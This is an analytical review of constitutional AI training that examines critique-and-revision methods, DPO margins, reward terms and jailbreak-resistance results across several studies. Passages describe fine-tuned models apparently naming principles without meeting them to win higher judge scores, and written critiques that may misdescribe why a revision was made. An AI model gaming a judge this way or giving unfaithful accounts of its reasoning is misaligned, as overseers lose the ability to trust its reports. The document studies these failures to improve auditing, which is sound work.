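| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The finished model sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained repeated emojis. In Zhang's explanation, the small model learned to repeat emojis and began repeating whole sentences too.

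The explanation is plausible, but Zhang didn't test it by training a second model without the emojis. All the figures describe the model after preference training, which could have caused or worsened the repetition. Bai and colleagues saw milder repetition in their own models, which told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts, and they blamed too much reinforcement learning. They also mixed in ordinary helpful answers. Zhang doesn't mention doing this, and the lack of such answers might explain some of the lost helpfulness.

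Zhang tried cleaning the data in a later student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, looping sentences and cut-off endings from the revisions, and later from the answers in the preference pairs. It had to preserve each answer's meaning and keep refusals as strong as they were.

Training on the cleaned data went smoothly. By the end of preference training, the model favoured the preferred answer in about 68% of pairs, up from 32% early on. Zhang calls the run "collapse-free", but the only evidence is training curves. Zhang had prepared tests of attack success, helpfulness and repetition but had not yet run them. The smooth curves are weak evidence that the repetition has gone, because by Zhang's own comparison they resemble the healthy part of the curves from the original run, which produced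 the model that repeated itself.

Even if the filter works, it can't fix a revision based on a false critique. Suppose a critique wrongly objects to a warning and the model deletes the warning. The filter would remove any emojis from the revision but wouldn't restore the warning, because it isn't allowed to add content. A filter would have to compare the revision with the draft and the principle to catch this kind of error.

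### Can revisions teach unusual principles?

In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues tested whether training on revisions can teach a model principles it wouldn't otherwise follow. They ran their critique-and-revision procedure on prompts from real chatbot conversations, using the constitution with twelve unusual principles, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,664 of the revised answers. Without the constitution in the prompt, the model's average score for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5. This was close to the full procedure's score with the constitution included.

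This is strong evidence that training on revised answers can teach a model principles. It's much weaker evidence about critiques, because most of the improvement in the main experiment came before any critique. Unlike in the 2022 set-up, half of the training prompts included the constitution, so the model could connect the answers with the principles behind them.

Bell and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. They used 1,364 pairs, each a draft and its revision, and the score barely changed, from 1.68 to 1.70. But the two methods had very different settings. Supervised training used a learning-rate multiplier 20 times as large as DPO's and made three passes over the data instead of two.

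The choice of pairs may be another reason for the poor result. DPO increases the margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^0 \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy, and $\beta$ is a constant. The model wrote both answers under the same constitution. If the draft and the revision both have a poetic framing, then making poetic framing more likely raises both terms and hardly changes $m$. DPO mostly teaches what the revision added to the draft, while supervised training teaches everything in the revision, including whatever was there before the critique. The small gain from DPO may partly reflect how little the revisions added.

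The score of 4.60 may also be too high. When Bell and colleagues put the fine-tuned models back into the *Reflect* procedure, the results could be worse than with an ordinary model. They suspect the fine-tuned models had learned to mention the principles by name without meeting them. Such answers might then pass the self-evaluation step and never be critiqued. The judge probably gives higher scores to answers that list the principles, so it may have overrated these answers too. A simple check would be to remove the principles' names from the answers and score them again.

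### Safer without following the constitution

Safety can improve even if a model follows its constitution no better than before. *C3AI* trained a Llama-based model on preference pairs for 11,230 conversations, using 58 of Anthropic's principles. The training involved no critiques or revisions, so it isn't evidence of whether those steps work. But *C3AI* evaluates the model on each principle separately, and evaluations of revision-trained models usually don't do this.

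A separate copy of Llama 3-8B compared the trained and baseline models' answers to 300 prompts. For each principle, it chose the answer that fitted better, so choosing the trained model's answer 50% of the time would mean no difference.

| Principle | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Non-Aggression | 62.7% |
| Medical Advisory Caution | 62.0% |
| Human Rights Respect | 34.3% |
| Friendly Response | 25.7% |
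| Humanity First | 24.7% |
| Ethical Sensitivity | 23.3% |
| All 58 principles | 45.5% |

On average, the judge rated the trained model slightly lower than the baseline for following its constitution. Yet the trained model scored higher on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (0.580, up from 0.447), and on a misuse test (0.700, up from 0.493). Someone looking only at the safety tests would probably conclude that the model had learned its principles.

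With 300 prompts, the margin of error for a single principle is about 6 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the extremes, but a weak judge might. In another part of the same work, Llama 3-8B's choices under a principle matched people's preferences only 57.8% of the time, although the people weren't applying the principle. Still, a falling rate of successful attacks, like the one in Zhang's replication, is poor evidence that a model has learned the specific principles in its constitution.

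### What can an auditor learn from a critique?

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques for transparency and to help uncover subtler harms. These reasons don't require the critiques to be in the training data, but they do require them to be reasonably accurate.

Bai and colleagues wanted transparency because using AI to supervise AI automates more decisions and could obscure how a model makes them. Written reasoning was supposed to let people check how those decisions were made. But a critique can mislead an auditor by misdescribing the draft or by giving a reason that didn't influence the revision.

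| | The revision depends on the critique | The revision doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| True critique | Helps the revision and explains it | Describes the draft correctly but doesn't explain the revision |
| False critique | Can spoil the revision, but helps explain why | Leaves the revision alone but misleads the auditor |

The bottom row is a problem for the argument that false critiques don't matter because the model ignores them. Ignoring a false critique protects the training data, but the critique is then useless as an explanation of the revision. If the model follows the false critique, the revision may be worse, but an auditor can at least see what went wrong.

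Suppose an auditor counts the critiques that mention sexism to find out how often the model revised an answer for being sexist. The request in the wifi example lists sexism among seven kinds of fault, so a model might mention it only because the request did, then rewrite the answer for some other reason. The count would partly measure how often the researchers had used the word. If the auditor then reworded the principle to change how the model handles sexism, the revisions might stay the same.

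A critique can point a reader to a dangerous sentence in a long draft even if it didn't influence the revision, and the reader can check that sentence without knowing whether it did. Repeated false critiques can also show that a model misunderstands a principle, for example if it applies one about children to every adult who asks about shoplifting. But both uses require someone to check the critiques against the drafts, and the method was partly meant to save human labour.

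*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used planted hints to show that written reasoning can reflect what drove an answer more accurately for some inputs and models than for others. If critiques are similar, they could explain revisions well under one principle and badly under another, even for the same model. An auditor would then need to run swap tests for each principle before relying on the critiques.

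Putting the critique before the revision allows the critique to influence the revision but doesn't guarantee that it will. Bell and colleagues chose this order in *Reflect* so that the model could use the critique while revising, and so that the critique wouldn't be a rationalisation after the fact. They acknowledge, however, that the reasoning might misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer.

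The hope that critiques help uncover subtle harms is harder to assess, because Bai and colleagues raised it only as a possibility. False critiques would probably do more damage here than in the burglary case. A capable reviser can see from the draft that a critique is wrong if the fault it invents would be obvious, but may have little besides the critique to go on if the fault is subtle.

### Training the model to write critiques

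The defence that false critiques never reach the trained model fails when researchers also train on the critiques. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (November 2026), Bell and colleagues taught five open models to write a draft, a decision to keep or revise it, a critique and a revision in one output. They wanted the models to apply new principles from the prompt without further training.

In the first phase, each model wrote drafts under 8 to 15 principles sampled from a pool of 125. GPT-4.1, a larger model, then decided whether each draft needed revising and, if so, wrote a critique and a revision. Bell and colleagues trained the smaller model to reproduce the whole sequence, so it learned from any false critique GPT-4.1 wrote as well as from the revision.

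The second phase was reinforcement learning. The model wrote several outputs for the same prompt, and training made the ones with higher rewards more likely. The reward is a weighted sum of six terms:

| Term | How Bell and colleagues score it |
|---|---|
| Format | Whether the output has the right tags and a consistent decision |
| Draft | Whether a judge prefers the draft to one by the untrained model |
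| Revision | Whether the judge prefers the revision to the draft |
| Both | A bonus if the model wins both comparisons |
| Rank | How the final answer ranks against others to the same prompt |
| Length | A penalty that grows once the output passes 512 tokens |

None of these terms measures whether the critique is true. The judge sees the constitution, the user's request and the answers, but not the critique. The critique's text directly affects the reward only through its tags and length.

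The model has an indirect incentive to write true critiques, because it writes the critique first and training reinforces whatever critiques come before successful revisions. If true critiques lead to better revisions, the model should gradually write more of them. But training also reinforces a false critique when a good revision follows it, and Bai and colleagues often saw this combination in 2022.

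The reward also encourages revision. Let $J$ be 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0 for a tie and −1 if it prefers the draft. The revision term is

$$r_{\text{rev}} = \max(-\lambda,\, J)$$

and it is 0 if the model keeps its draft. If $\lambda$ is less than 1, a failed revision costs less than a successful one earns. On this term alone, revising pays whenever

$$P(\text{win}) > \lambda\, P(\text{lose})$$

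If $\lambda$ were 0.5, for example, revising would increase the expected reward even if it made the answer worse almost twice as often as better. The bonus for winning both comparisons adds to the incentive, since the model can get it only by revising. This may help explain why the trained models revise over 90% of the time. A model has to write a critique to justify each revision, even when the draft was already fine.

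### Better answers, unchecked critiques

The training clearly improves the answers. The table gives win rates on principles not used in training, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and ties counted as half a win.

| Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The untrained model, with the principles in its prompt | 82.5% to 94.7% |
| The untrained model, prompted to critique and revise | 66.8% to 86.9% |
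| Standard constitutional AI, with the principles in the prompt | 77.1% |
| Standard constitutional AI, without them | 76.8% |

The first two rows cover all five models, and the last two cover only Olmo-3-7B. Bell and colleagues also recruited 162 people to check the judge. The majority preferred the trained model's answer in about 85% of cases, while the judge preferred it in 91% on the same kinds of comparison, so the judge may be slightly biased towards the trained model.

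Length may partly explain why the trained models beat models prompted to critique and revise. Across all models, the trained versions' final answers were about twice as long as the prompted versions'. Win rates stayed largely the same when Bell and colleagues limited the difference in length, with the possible exception of Olmo-3-7B. When the trained Olmo-3-7B's answer was the same length as the prompted version's or shorter, it won only 45% of 62 comparisons, and that sample is too small to tell whether it was better or worse.

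The comparison with standard constitutional AI doesn't show whether training on critiques is better than discarding them. Standard training teaches a fixed set of principles, whereas this test used new ones, which *Reflect-Reasoning* was designed to handle. On financial principles, *Reflect-Reasoning*'s win rate fell to 59.0% when the standard model had the principles in its prompt. The *Reflect-Reasoning* model also wrote about six times as many tokens per prompt on the main test, because its output included its reasoning. A more direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same drafts and revisions, but remove the critiques for one.

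Bell and colleagues tested whether the second phase adds anything. After the first phase alone, their Tulu model beat the untrained version 78.2% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to 94.7%, or to 89.2% when the untrained Tulu was the judge during training. So the gains don't come entirely from imitating a stronger model or optimizing for its judgments. These results don't show whether the critiques improved.

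The length of the critiques is weak evidence that the reward doesn't depend much on detailed criticism. The trained Qwen model's critiques averaged 137 tokens, compared with 488 when Bell and colleagues only prompted the model to critique, while its revisions grew from 655 tokens to 1,297. Mistral's critiques, however, grew from 107 tokens to 329. A short critique can also be more accurate than a long one, and the models may have learned these lengths from GPT-4.1's examples.

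Bell and colleagues say deployers and users can audit the written reasoning. In one printed example, the model refuses to help promote separatism, criticises its refusal for not suggesting lawful alternatives, and then suggests community forums and educational campaigns. A reader can easily follow this, but a clear critique may still be unreliable. Rewarding accuracy would help, but only if the judge could recognise false critiques. Even a perfect accuracy score wouldn't show that the critique had shaped the revision.

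### What Anthropic has said about its current training

Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether it still uses critique and revision under its January 2026 constitution. Besides the answers and rankings described earlier, Claude now produces data that helps it learn and understand the constitution itself. The supervised data in 2022 did not include this kind of material. Claude could produce the answers by revising drafts or by writing them directly with the constitution in its prompt.

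Nolan (2026) writes in the *Fortune* report *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the model uses the new constitution to critique and revise its own responses during training. This is the reporter's description, not the company's, and it may be based on the older method.

In May 2026, Anthropic described experiments with a different approach on its alignment research blog. The researchers trained a base model on documents written by language models, including fictional stories and discussions of who Claude is. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of chat transcripts, mainly to get it used to the conversation format. A model trained this way can learn about its intended values directly from the documents instead of inferring them from revised answers. If Anthropic still uses critiques to produce some of its training data, outsiders can't tell whether it discards them, trains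 on them or checks that they are true.
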